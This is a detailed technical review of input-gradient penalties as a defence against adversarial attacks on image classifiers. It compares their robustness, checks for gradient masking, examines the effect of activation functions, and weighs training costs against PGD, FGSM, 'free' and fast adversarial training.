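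They also ran a test that gradient masking could not distort. Randomised smoothing, an existing method, classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, the smoothed classifier provably gives the same answer for every change to the image up to a certain L2 distance. At a distance of 0.5, smoothing certified correct answers for 37% of CIFAR-10 images with the penalised network and 8% with the undefended one. Networks trained specifically for smoothing reached 43%, or 57% when their training also included attacks. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the network alone, but the result is good evidence that the penalty does more than disable gradient attacks.

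### A penalised transformer on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues brought the penalty much closer to adversarial training in 2024. They started from a Swin Transformer of the "base" size, Swin-B, that had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way. They then trained it for 100 epochs to minimise

$$0.8\,L(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1,$$

with $\epsilon = 4/255$ and $\sigma = 0.225$. Dividing by $\sigma$ is necessary because the network receives pixel values rescaled by roughly that factor. The norm is the L1 norm, unsquared, as the first-order derivation recommends for L-infinity attacks. Relative to the ordinary loss, the penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the derivation gives for a budget of 4/255, so to first order the network was training against a budget of 6/255. They computed the penalty by exact double backpropagation.

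The comparison network began from a similar checkpoint and went through PGD-3 adversarial training at 4/255. The training recipe was otherwise the same, apart from changes to the learning rate and batch size. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | Unmodified images | Budget 1/255 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
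| PGD-3 at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At the standard budget, the penalised network had 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. The difference was 4.54 points at 4/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the differences at the smaller budgets might have been larger if the adversarial training had used smaller budgets.

They tested larger budgets with 100-step PGD because AutoAttack would have taken too much computation at so many budgets. The gap widened at budgets above 4/255 but stayed below 10 percentage points up to 32/255. At budgets below 12/255, the penalised network's accuracy was still about a hundred times the 0.1% that guessing would give.

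A stronger penalty made the model slightly more robust. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, lowering the weight of the ordinary loss to match and training for another 30 epochs increased robust accuracy to 52.48%. Accuracy on unmodified images fell by about 1.5 points.

These results are far better than those from 2019. At 2/255, Finlay and Oberman's ImageNet network had a top-five accuracy of 47%, while the penalised Swin Transformer had a top-one accuracy of 66%. The two studies differ in architecture, penalty and training recipe, so this comparison can't show what caused the improvement.

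On CIFAR-10, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a much smaller network, a PreActResNet-18, and a budget of 8/255. The penalised version was 39.60% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 42.05% for the version trained with PGD-3, but it was more accurate on unmodified images, at 77.74% against 69.81%. The PGD-3 version is a weak competitor, because Mądry and colleagues' larger 2017 network was more accurate both on unmodified images and under AutoAttack.

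### Why the activation function matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the activation function. Older image networks usually use ReLU, while the Swin Transformer uses GELU. *RCR-AF* (2025), which proposes a new activation function, gives the standard formulas for these and for a third, SiLU, also known as Swish:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

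$\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. All three functions are close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. The slopes of GELU and SiLU change gradually, while ReLU's slope jumps at zero.

To isolate the effect, the researchers took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and made copies with GELU or SiLU in place of every ReLU. The swap reduced accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each network for three epochs, including the ReLU version to keep the comparison fair. They then trained every version for 50 epochs, once with the gradient penalty and once with PGD-3.

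| Training | Activation | Unmodified images | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% |
| PGD-3 | ReLU | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| PGD-3 | GELU | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| PGD-3 | SiLU | 60.58% | 33.40% |

With ReLU, the penalty left the network unable to classify even unmodified images. With either smooth function, the penalised network came within 3 points of adversarial training. Switching from ReLU to GELU raised robust accuracy by about 23 points under the penalty but only 1 point under adversarial training. On this evidence, ReLU's jumps hardly matter in adversarial training, although *RCR-AF* describes them as particularly problematic there.

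This happens because double backpropagation does not account for ReLUs switching on or off. Take a single unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $z = wx + b$, where $w = 10$ and $z$ is currently 0.01. The unit is on, and its slope with respect to $x$ is 10. Lowering $b$ by just over 0.01 would switch the unit off and reduce the slope to 0. But the slope stays at 10 until the unit switches off, so its derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, and the optimiser cannot use it to detect that lowering $b$ would help. For the same reason, the optimiser cannot detect when an update is about to switch on a unit with a steep slope.

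With GELU, the slope is $w\,(\Phi(z) + z\,\varphi(z))$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, and its derivative with respect to $b$ is

$$w\,\varphi(z)\,(2 - z^2),$$

or about 8 in this example. The optimiser can therefore see that lowering $b$ reduces the slope, and by how much. In a ReLU network with a great many units, each update can switch some of them on or off, so a step that should lower the penalty according to its derivative may raise it instead.

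In 2017, Varga and colleagues saw no training problems from these jumps, but they were using the penalty to improve accuracy rather than to resist attacks. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks, which did become more robust, also used ReLU. Their finite-difference method may have helped, because it compares the loss at two separate points and so includes the effect of any unit that switches on between them. Nobody has tested this explanation. The 2024 experiment therefore shows only that a ReLU network failed with one recipe and a strong penalty.

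Earlier failures may also have had causes other than ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that training collapsed even in smooth networks when the initial learning rate was high or the optimiser didn't adapt its step size for each weight. They suggest that drastic changes in gradient norms at the start of training may have spoiled earlier attempts.

In one of those earlier attempts, Seck and colleagues penalised the gradients of the class outputs in three small ReLU networks on MNIST. With their strongest penalty, the networks' average accuracies under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 were 45%, 30% and 6%. They concluded that the penalty helps but isn't enough by itself.

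### Checks for gradient masking

A vanishing gradient can make a test overstate a network's robustness. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested an undefended ResNet-50, ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of images, although AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The L1 norm of the input gradient averaged 0.03 on the images where PGD failed and 3,021 on the others. PGD probably failed on those images because it had almost no gradient to follow.

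Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for signs of masking in their penalised Swin Transformer by following a published checklist for testing defences:

- They computed adversarial examples on the adversarially trained network and used them against the penalised one, which classified 63.59% correctly. Its accuracy was lower, 54%, when the same 100-step attack used its own gradients. With masked gradients, the transferred examples would often do more damage.
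- They ran an extended version of AutoAttack with an additional loss based on logits and an additional search for the decision boundary. It succeeded on only 0.08% more images.
- They doubled the number of steps in every part of AutoAttack except Square Attack, which already uses 5,000 queries. This added 0.02%.
- They increased the budget until accuracy approached zero, as it should when an attacker can change the image almost without limit.

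They also ran PGD with the raw gradient instead of its sign, keeping the L-infinity limit. Accuracy was 65%, so this attack was weaker than the usual version, as expected from theory.

Distilled networks would have failed several of these checks. The checks and the AutoAttack results together are strong evidence against gradient masking in this network. The evidence is less complete for Finlay and Oberman's networks, because their paper reports only the best result of the four attacks, not the result of each.

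### Why adversarial training still does better

At the original images, the input gradients of the penalised and adversarially trained Swin Transformers have the same average L2 norm, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the undefended network. The curvature of the loss relative to the size of the gradient is also nearly the same, averaging 2.15 for the penalised network and 2.17 for the adversarially trained one.

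The two networks behave differently farther from the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tracked the loss from each image towards an adversarial example found by five-step PGD. The penalised network started with the lower loss, but its gradient and curvature grew faster along the way, and it ended with the higher loss. At random points within the budget, the penalised network's loss departed from a straight line by more than twice as much on average as the other's, though still by far less than the undefended network's.

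The theory predicts this, since only PGD training uses points some distance from the image. The penalty's effect does weaken with distance, as Papernot and colleagues argued, but on ImageNet it extended much further than their objection suggested.

Johnson and Rim describe the same limit for a related method, which penalises a network's sensitivity along a few directions calculated without any input gradient. In an experiment with 784 input values, removing the part of the adversarial changes that lay along seven of these directions eliminated about two thirds of the damage, while removing the part along seven random directions eliminated almost none. But the directions depend on which units are active at the unmodified image, so they become inaccurate once an attack has switched many units on or off. Multi-step adversarial training did substantially better than their method at large perturbation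 budgets.

Training on FGSM examples is equivalent to a gradient penalty for very small budgets, but it was less reliable than the penalty itself. In a 100-epoch run by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the FGSM-trained network stayed close to the penalised one until about epoch 43, when its accuracy under ten-step PGD was 0.8 points lower. Its robustness then collapsed, and at epoch 57 it was 52% accurate under FGSM but only 9.78% accurate under 100-step PGD. A network can learn to keep its loss low at the one point that FGSM tests while leaving it high elsewhere within the budget. The penalty instead measures the slope of the loss at the image, and the penalised network did not collapse.

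The researchers also tried to close the gap by changing the inputs on which they computed the penalty. Using images with random noise added raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. When they trained the adversarially trained network for one more epoch with the penalty computed on PGD-3 examples, it reached 56.49%, barely above the 56.12% from adversarial training alone. The penalty therefore seems to add little once a network has trained on multi-step attacks.

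### Gradients that follow the edges in an image

The input gradients of a robust network tend to look like the image. They are large along edges, where brightness changes quickly, and small in flat areas such as sky. For each image, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the correlation between the logarithms of the loss gradient's size and the edge strength. The correlation averaged −0.44 for the undefended Swin Transformer and +0.57 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained networks.

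To find out whether this pattern helps make a network robust or is only a by-product, they trained a network to produce it directly. They replaced the penalty on gradient size with a term that rewards alignment between the gradient of a class's logit and a map of the image's edges. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which depends only on direction, so the new term doesn't force the gradient to be small. The network classified 76.80% of unmodified images correctly. Its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 35.02%, about 60% of the robust accuracy from adversarial training. Training needed 128 epochs instead of 100.

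The penalty produces a surprising amount of robustness, given that it has no term for gradient size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as significant evidence that making gradients resemble images directly causes robustness. They hope the finding will help researchers design networks that are robust even after ordinary training.

Their failed attempts suggest that the smoothness of the gradient may matter as much as its alignment with edges. In one, they aligned only the absolute size of the gradient with the edges. The resulting gradients were large at the edges, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network wasn't robust, so concentrating the gradient on edges is not enough. The successful version used signed gradients and an edge map that is never negative, so it also favoured gradients with the same sign at neighbouring pixels. One way to test this explanation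 would be to align the gradients with another smooth, non-negative map, such as the edges of a different image.

### Later measurements and criticism

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a November 2026 study of human and machine judgements, provides an independent measurement. It reports AutoAttack results at 4/255 for 21 robust ImageNet networks on the same 1,000 images. Two of the networks, a Swin-B and the larger Swin-L, appear under the RobustBench names for Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' 2024 work.

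| Network | Unmodified images | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| Best other Swin-B | 77.6% | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 79.6% | 58.9% | 55.5% |
| Best other Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

The Swin-B result agrees with the original 51.58%, since a sample of 1,000 images can easily be off by 1.5 points. The gap to the best network of the same type has also barely changed since 2024. The gap is wider for the larger network, at 6.8 points, so the penalty may benefit less from a bigger network than adversarial training does. But the rival networks also differ in their training recipes, so this is only weak evidence.

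The same data provide another check for masking. If the two networks were resisting PGD because of misleading gradients, AutoAttack should lower their accuracy by an unusually large amount. It lowered their accuracy by 2.5 and 3.4 points, which is within the range of 1.1 to 6.0 points for the other 19 networks.

Models more robust than the 2024 baseline already existed. The best ImageNet model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 62.12%, about 10 points higher than the penalised Swin-B, although it uses a larger architecture. The penalised network is still better than the average of 46.69% for the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel collected. On unmodified images, it is 6.4 points less accurate than the ordinary Swin-B, while the models on the leaderboard lose an average of 8.5 points relative to ordinary networks of the same architecture.

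Yang et al. (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, question whether the size of the input gradient is the right thing to penalise. They interpret a classifier as implicitly describing how probable different images are. They argue that the usual penalty smooths the conditional density of images, which depends on the class, or the joint density of images and classes, and that this can limit robustness. They propose smoothing the marginal density instead, which describes how probable an image is whatever its class. Their argument might explain the gap to adversarial training, but the measurements along the attack path explain it more directly.

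*DREG* (2026) makes a different criticism. A network's input gradient can be small even though individual layers amplify or distort the signal, if later layers happen to cancel the effect. *DREG* therefore penalises the derivatives within each layer, and reports that this consistently did better than an input gradient penalty. An attacker can exploit the amplification only where the cancellation fails. Layers whose effects cancel at a training image may not do so a short distance away, which would make the first-order prediction unreliable there. *DREG* presents its method as a general-purpose penalty, so its results don't settle which penalty is the better defence.

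### Attacks, norms and data still to be tested

Neither main study designed an attack specifically against the gradient penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues answer the checklist's item on adaptive attacks by citing the variety of attacks in AutoAttack, but AutoAttack uses the same set of attacks for every defence.

The penalised network's measured gradient is smallest near the original image and grows with distance, so an adapted attack could start from many points near the edge of the budget, or use a loss whose gradient is large from the start. A complete collapse is unlikely, since more steps and additional losses hardly changed the result in the existing checks. But a drop of a few more points is quite possible, and would matter because the two methods are only 4.54 points apart.

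The 2024 results also cover only L-infinity attacks. A network trained with an L1 penalty might do less well against L2 attacks, or against attacks like JSMA that change a few pixels by a large amount. The penalty relies on a local approximation of the loss, which is least reliable for changes that large. Finlay and Oberman did test L2 attacks, but on ReLU networks and without a suitable adversarially trained network for comparison.

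The 2026 measurement used networks that were already trained, and no independent group appears to have repeated the training on ImageNet. A group that did so could also combine smooth activations with finite differences, which the two studies tested separately.

Almost all the evidence comes from photographs and images of characters. A gradient penalty limits the effect of very small changes, so it offers no clear protection in text or malware detection, where replacing a word or adding a feature is a large change to the input. The penalty may suit audio better, because an attacker can make small changes throughout a recording, much as they can to the pixels of an image.

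## What each defence costs to train

Networks trained with a gradient penalty are usually less robust than those trained with multi-step adversarial training, so the case for the penalty depends largely on how much computation it saves. The inventors of defensive distillation also presented their method as needing little computation. Neither of these methods nor adversarial training adds any computation once training is over, but Finlay and Oberman point out that randomised smoothing needs tens of thousands of runs through the network for each prediction.

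### Counting passes

We can measure training compute in passes, where a pass is one run forward or backward through the network. Ordinary training takes two passes per image, one forward to compute the loss and one backward to compute the weight gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so adversarial training with $K$ steps takes $2(K+1)$ passes per image, which is 4 for a single step, 8 for PGD-3 and 16 for PGD-7.

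Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count the gradient penalty as 5 passes. With finite differences, these are a forward pass on the image, a backward pass to its pixels, a forward pass on the shifted image, and a final backward pass that counts twice because it goes through both forward passes. Double backpropagation uses only four: a forward pass, a backward pass to the pixels, and a final backward pass that counts twice because it goes through both. The fifth presumably accounts for the extra work of differentiating a backward pass. By this count, training with the penalty takes 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary training, more than one-step adversarial training but less than two-step.

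Yu and colleagues described the overhead of their gradient penalty as one extra backpropagation, for a total of 3 passes. This total is too low, because the second backward pass covers a longer chain of operations than an ordinary one.

Defensive distillation takes two full training runs, plus one forward pass per image to produce the soft labels. Papernot and colleagues trained each network for 50 epochs, which comes to 201 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 100 for training a single network.

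### Measured training times

Three studies allow a comparison with ordinary training of the same network. Ross and Doshi-Velez reported roughly how many times longer training took for their small convolutional networks. Finlay and Oberman timed whole training runs, using one graphics processor (GPU) for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed single batches of ImageNet images on eight GPUs and averaged over three runs.

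| Network | Training method | Multiple expected from passes | Reported multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, 2017 | Gradient penalty, exact | 2.5 | slightly over 2 |
| Small networks, 2017 | Defensive distillation | 2 | 2, by definition |
| Small networks, 2017 | FGSM adversarial training | 2 | close to 3 |
| ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Gradient penalty, finite differences | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| ResNeXt-34, CIFAR-10 | Seven-step PGD | 8 | 5.87 |
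| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Gradient penalty, finite differences | 2.5 | 1.61–1.67 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | Gradient penalty, exact | 2.5 | 2.47 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | PGD-3 | 4 | 3.93 |

Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 runs took 2.06 hours with ordinary training, 5.15 with the stronger penalty and 12.10 with seven-step PGD at 8/255. The Swin Transformer took 0.749 seconds per batch with ordinary training, 1.848 with the penalty and 2.943 with three-step PGD. The penalty took 57% less time than seven-step PGD, but only 37% less than three-step PGD.

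The FGSM figure exceeds the pass count because Ross and Doshi-Velez averaged the loss over unmodified and attacked images. Computing the attack takes two passes and training on both versions of the image takes four. The total is six, three times as many as ordinary training. Training on the attacked images alone would have taken four passes. Reusing the first forward pass would have saved one of the six.

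Seven-step PGD took less time than expected from its pass count, probably because an attack step can skip part of the backward pass. A typical layer needs one large matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one for the derivatives with respect to its inputs and one for those with respect to its weights. A PGD step needs only the input derivatives, so it takes two multiplications per layer, while ordinary training takes three. Seven-step training should therefore take $(7 \times 2 + 3)/3 \approx 5.7$ times as long as ordinary training, close to the measured 5.87. The same method gives a factor of 2 for exact double backpropagation, close to what Ross and Doshi-Velez found. For PGD-3 on the Swin Transformer, it gives 3 but the measured factor was 3.93, so the time saved probably depends on how the software computes the attack.

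Training ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 20.30 hours without the penalty, 32.60 hours with the weaker penalty and 33.87 hours with the stronger one. These are increases of 61% and 67%, although Finlay and Oberman give the increase as only 50% in their introduction. Both are well below the 150% expected from the pass count. One possible reason is that each training step includes time spent loading and preparing large images, which the penalty doesn't increase.

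Small differences between such timings mean little. Finlay and Oberman trained two CIFAR-10 networks with seven-step PGD, one with perturbations of up to 2/255 and the other with perturbations of up to 8/255. Both needed the same number of passes, but one run took 10.82 hours and the other 12.10.

### Longer runs, memory and tuning

Time per batch reflects total training time only if every method trains for the same number of batches. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained all their networks for 15,000 batches, but their training curves suggested that penalised networks take longer to converge. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, the ordinary network trained for 50 epochs, while the networks trained with the gradient penalty and with PGD-3 adversarial training each ran for 300. Ordinary training took 100 passes per image, the penalty 1,500 and PGD-3 2,400. The penalty therefore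 needed five eighths as many passes as adversarial training, but 15 times as many as ordinary training.

On ImageNet, starting from a network already trained on the task shortened each full run from 300 epochs to 100, or from roughly three weeks to one week on eight GPUs. The timings in the table leave out the original training, which someone else had done.

Double backpropagation also needs more memory, because it has to store the intermediate results of the first backward pass until the final one has used them. Ross and Doshi-Velez note that distillation and adversarial training don't need this extra memory. PGD can discard its intermediate results after each step, so its memory use need not grow with the number of steps. A defender who runs short of memory has to use smaller batches or more GPUs, which a count of passes doesn't reflect.

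Finite differences avoid second derivatives, which some software doesn't support for every operation, but the computer still has to store the intermediate results of two forward runs. Finlay and Oberman found finite differences faster than double backpropagation, by roughly 10% on MNIST-sized networks and 50% on CIFAR-10 networks. They expected this gap to make double backpropagation impractical for large networks, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later used it to train a Swin Transformer with 2.47 times the compute of ordinary training. The two studies used different networks, hardware and software, so we can't tell from them how much time finite differences would save on a transformer.

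Searching for a good penalty weight can take more compute than applying the penalty. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a separate network for each value of $\lambda$ they tried. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding for ImageNet, so they took their finished network and trained it for another 30 epochs at each new value. At 5 passes per image per epoch, each value took 150 passes per image. The main 100-epoch run took 300 fewer passes per image than PGD-3 would have, so trying two more values would use up the saving. Adversarial training also has settings to tune, but the most important one, the budget, follows from the attacks the defender wants to resist.

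Defensive distillation requires a similar search. Papernot and colleagues wrote that defenders would have to find a suitable temperature by experiment, and tried nine themselves. Both networks train at the chosen temperature, so trying nine temperatures takes 18 training runs for each dataset.

### The claims of 2015

Papernot and colleagues nevertheless wrote that distillation "introduces very little overhead during training". If overhead means computation, this is wrong, since the method doubles the training computation even before any search for a temperature. Elsewhere in the paper they argued more convincingly that training happens once, whereas a slower network delays its users with every image, so a defence may reasonably lengthen training somewhat. That argument also applies to a gradient penalty.

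They also listed double backpropagation among the methods that degrade training performance, and said that making derivatives smaller was very hard or expensive. Later measurements show little difference in speed between the two defences. Training with the penalty takes between about 1.6 and 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, and distillation takes twice as long. The warning was more reasonable if "performance" meant the quality of the trained network. Penalised networks can converge slowly, and a strong penalty ruined the ResNet-50 that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with ReLUs, which Papernot and colleagues also used in their networks.

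Distillation has the practical advantage that each of its two runs is ordinary training, with no second derivatives or extra memory. This advantage matters less because distillation does not make the network much harder to attack.

### "Free" adversarial training

When Finlay and Oberman published their timings in 2019, seven-step PGD was the natural method to compare with. Cheaper forms of adversarial training were already appearing. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, observed that ordinary training wastes an opportunity. By the time a backward pass has computed the gradients for all the weights, it has nearly reached the pixels, so the input gradient costs almost nothing extra. Their method uses both gradients from the same pass:

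1. Add the current perturbation to a batch of images, run forward and backward, and keep both the weight gradient and the input gradient.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move the perturbation by the full budget along the signs of the input gradient, and pull back any value that has left the budget.
4. Repeat these steps on the same batch until it has had $m$ turns, then move to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

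Repeating each batch $m$ times lets the attack build up over several steps. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total computation the same.

On CIFAR-10, their wide residual network trained in 785 minutes with each batch repeated $m=8$ times, against 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was 46.82%, slightly above the PGD-trained network's 45.84%. Too many repeats reduce accuracy because the network sees each batch in fewer separate epochs. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.45% at $m=2$ to 83.94% at $m=10$.

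On ImageNet, "free" adversarial training took about two days on four GPUs. Shafahi and colleagues note that two earlier groups used 53 and 128 GPUs for adversarial training on the same dataset, though those groups trained against targeted attacks.

"Free" training takes only about two fifths as much computation as a gradient penalty, which removes much of the penalty's original appeal. The penalty may still preserve accuracy better. Finlay and Oberman's penalised network correctly classified 91% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images and about 41% of images attacked with a budget of 8/255. The "free" network with the most similar accuracy on unmodified images, at $m=2$, classified only about 33% correctly under attack. But the two studies used different networks and attacks. Finlay and Oberman's PGD-trained network was also more robust than the one in Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, so some of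 the difference probably comes from the network.

The method is still used, for example for all the adversarially trained networks in *Defense That Attacks* (2025). Another method, YOPO, reduces the attack's computation by confining most of its inner loop to the network's first layer. Shafahi and colleagues matched YOPO's best reported CIFAR-10 result by using the same larger network and batch size, reaching 48.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD compared with YOPO's 47.98%.

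### One step from a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to training on FGSM examples, which most researchers had dismissed as too weak. They suspected that "free" training worked mainly because its attack didn't start at the original image. So they started each attack at a random point within the budget, took one step along the signs of the gradient, and clipped any change that exceeded the budget. An epoch of this training takes as much computation as two epochs of ordinary training.

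They also borrowed techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. These included a learning rate that rises and then falls, which reduces the number of epochs, and lower-precision arithmetic for some of the calculations. With these techniques applied to all three methods, the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were:

| Adversarial training | Minutes | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
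|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 12.2 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| "Free", $m=8$ | 20.9 | 78.38% | 46.18% |
| Seven-step PGD | 68.8 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Seven-step PGD was still the most robust, by more than four points, but it took over five times as long to train as the single-step method. The general techniques made an even larger difference to training time. Wong and colleagues list 4,966 minutes for the original seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues, about 72 times as long as Wong's version. The two groups used different networks, so this ratio doesn't measure the speed-up alone, but it is far larger than the gap between a gradient penalty and PGD. A defender with a slow training recipe may save more time by improving the recipe than by changing the defence.

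On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues trained a network in 12 hours that kept 43% accuracy at a budget of 2/255. Training with Finlay and Oberman's strongest penalty took almost 34 hours and gave 47% accuracy at the same budget, but on an easier test, which only requires the correct label to be among the network's top five answers. Their code also came from a DAWNBench entry. The hardware differed, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but on this evidence the 2019 penalty was neither the fastest nor the most effective way to train a robust ImageNet network.

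### When single-step training fails

A network trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD while still resisting FGSM, an effect that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, training on attacks that started from the original image led to 0.00% accuracy under PGD. So did training on attacks from a random start when the step size was 16/255 instead of 10/255. With early stopping, the two versions reached 38.86% and 40.38% under PGD, respectively, but only about 71% on unmodified images.

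Random starts may only delay the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that they delayed it from epoch 20 to epoch 70 on CIFAR-10. The method of Wong and colleagues therefore worked partly because their training schedules were short. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer using FGSM with random starts, and it also collapsed partway through a 100-epoch run.

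Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that random starts don't prevent the collapse at larger budgets either. They also disputed that random starts help by making the attacked images more varied. When they modified ten-step PGD training to test this, the network reached 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for the standard version. They argue instead that a random start makes the final change shorter on average. Plain FGSM always produces a change of L2 length $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With a random start, their upper bound on the expected length lies between $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$. The loss is closer to a straight line over a shorter distance, so a single step finds a better attack.

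This explanation led to a remedy called gradient alignment, or GradAlign. It adds a penalty when the input gradient at a training image points in a different direction from the input gradient at a perturbed version of that image. If the two directions agree, the loss is nearly linear between the images, and one step is enough to find a strong attack. But training has to differentiate through these input gradients, which is the same step that makes other gradient penalties slow to train. A defender who needs GradAlign to keep single-step training stable therefore loses much of the computation that single-step training saves.

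Other remedies change where the attack starts. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes one method that learns a starting point for each image and another that uses information from earlier epochs. Such methods avoid a second full attack step, but a defender may have to store a perturbation for every training image. Two-step PGD is simpler. It amounts to FGSM training that starts from another FGSM example, and it takes 6 passes.

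Researchers are still working on the collapse. *SORA* (2026) proposes another fast form of adversarial training and includes plain FGSM training as a baseline to test whether other methods avoid the collapse.

A gradient penalty takes about 5 passes, while single-step training takes 4. The extra pass may be worthwhile, since the Swin Transformer trained with the penalty didn't collapse under the same 100-epoch schedule. "Free" training needs less compute than either.

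### A penalty that needs no input gradient

Johnson and Rim tried in August 2026 to remove the input gradient from training altogether. Their method uses the forward pass to estimate how the network's nonlinear parts affect its logits. For each ReLU layer $\ell$, it takes the difference between the values after and before the ReLU, then sends this difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out:

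$$\phi_\ell = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_{\ell+1}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell) - z_\ell\big).$$

Here $z_\ell$ holds the values entering the ReLU, and each $A$ is the linear part of a later layer together with its bias. $\phi_\ell$ is a vector of changes to the logits. Training multiplies $\phi_\ell$ by a random number between −1 and 1, adds the product to the network's logits, and penalises any resulting loss of confidence in the network's current answer. It does this for every ReLU layer and then updates the weights with a single backward pass.

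Johnson and Rim timed this on a small convolutional network for MNIST. An epoch took 12.7 seconds. Adversarial training with $K$ steps took about

$$5.4 + 2.65K \text{ seconds},$$

so the new method cost as much as 2.8 PGD steps. It was 8.7 times faster than the 40-step training that researchers often use on MNIST, but only about 5% faster than three-step training. If the fixed 5.4 seconds is the cost of an ordinary epoch, as Johnson and Rim suggest, their method costs 2.35 times as much as ordinary training. That is hardly less than a standard gradient penalty, which they didn't time. They acknowledge that "free" and single-step training are cheaper.

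Training might also take more computation in deeper networks, because each ReLU layer requires its own partial forward run. Even this small network needed seven runs. It had three ordinary ReLU layers, and Johnson and Rim had to rewrite its two pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch, as four more. They suggest combining the partial runs into one sweep through the network, but their timings don't include this. The sweep couldn't just add the differences together, because that would give only the sum of the vectors, and the penalty uses each one separately.

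The time per epoch also leaves out some tuning. With standard fixed settings, accuracy on unmodified images fell by one or two percentage points. Johnson and Rim recovered the lost accuracy by adjusting the penalty's strength at every update and choosing the best of 25 networks trained from different random starting weights.

Johnson and Rim's method matched three-step PGD training up to a budget of 2% of the image's L2 norm, and 40-step training up to 1.2%. Attacks this small do little damage even to an undefended network, which still classified 98.63% of images correctly under AutoAttack at 2%, compared with 98.97% for the new method and 99.02% after 40-step training. At 15%, accuracy was 17.54% for the undefended network, 60.33% for the new method, 72.53% after three-step training and 76.03% after 40-step training. Johnson and Rim tested only on MNIST and don't claim that the results carry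 over to larger images.
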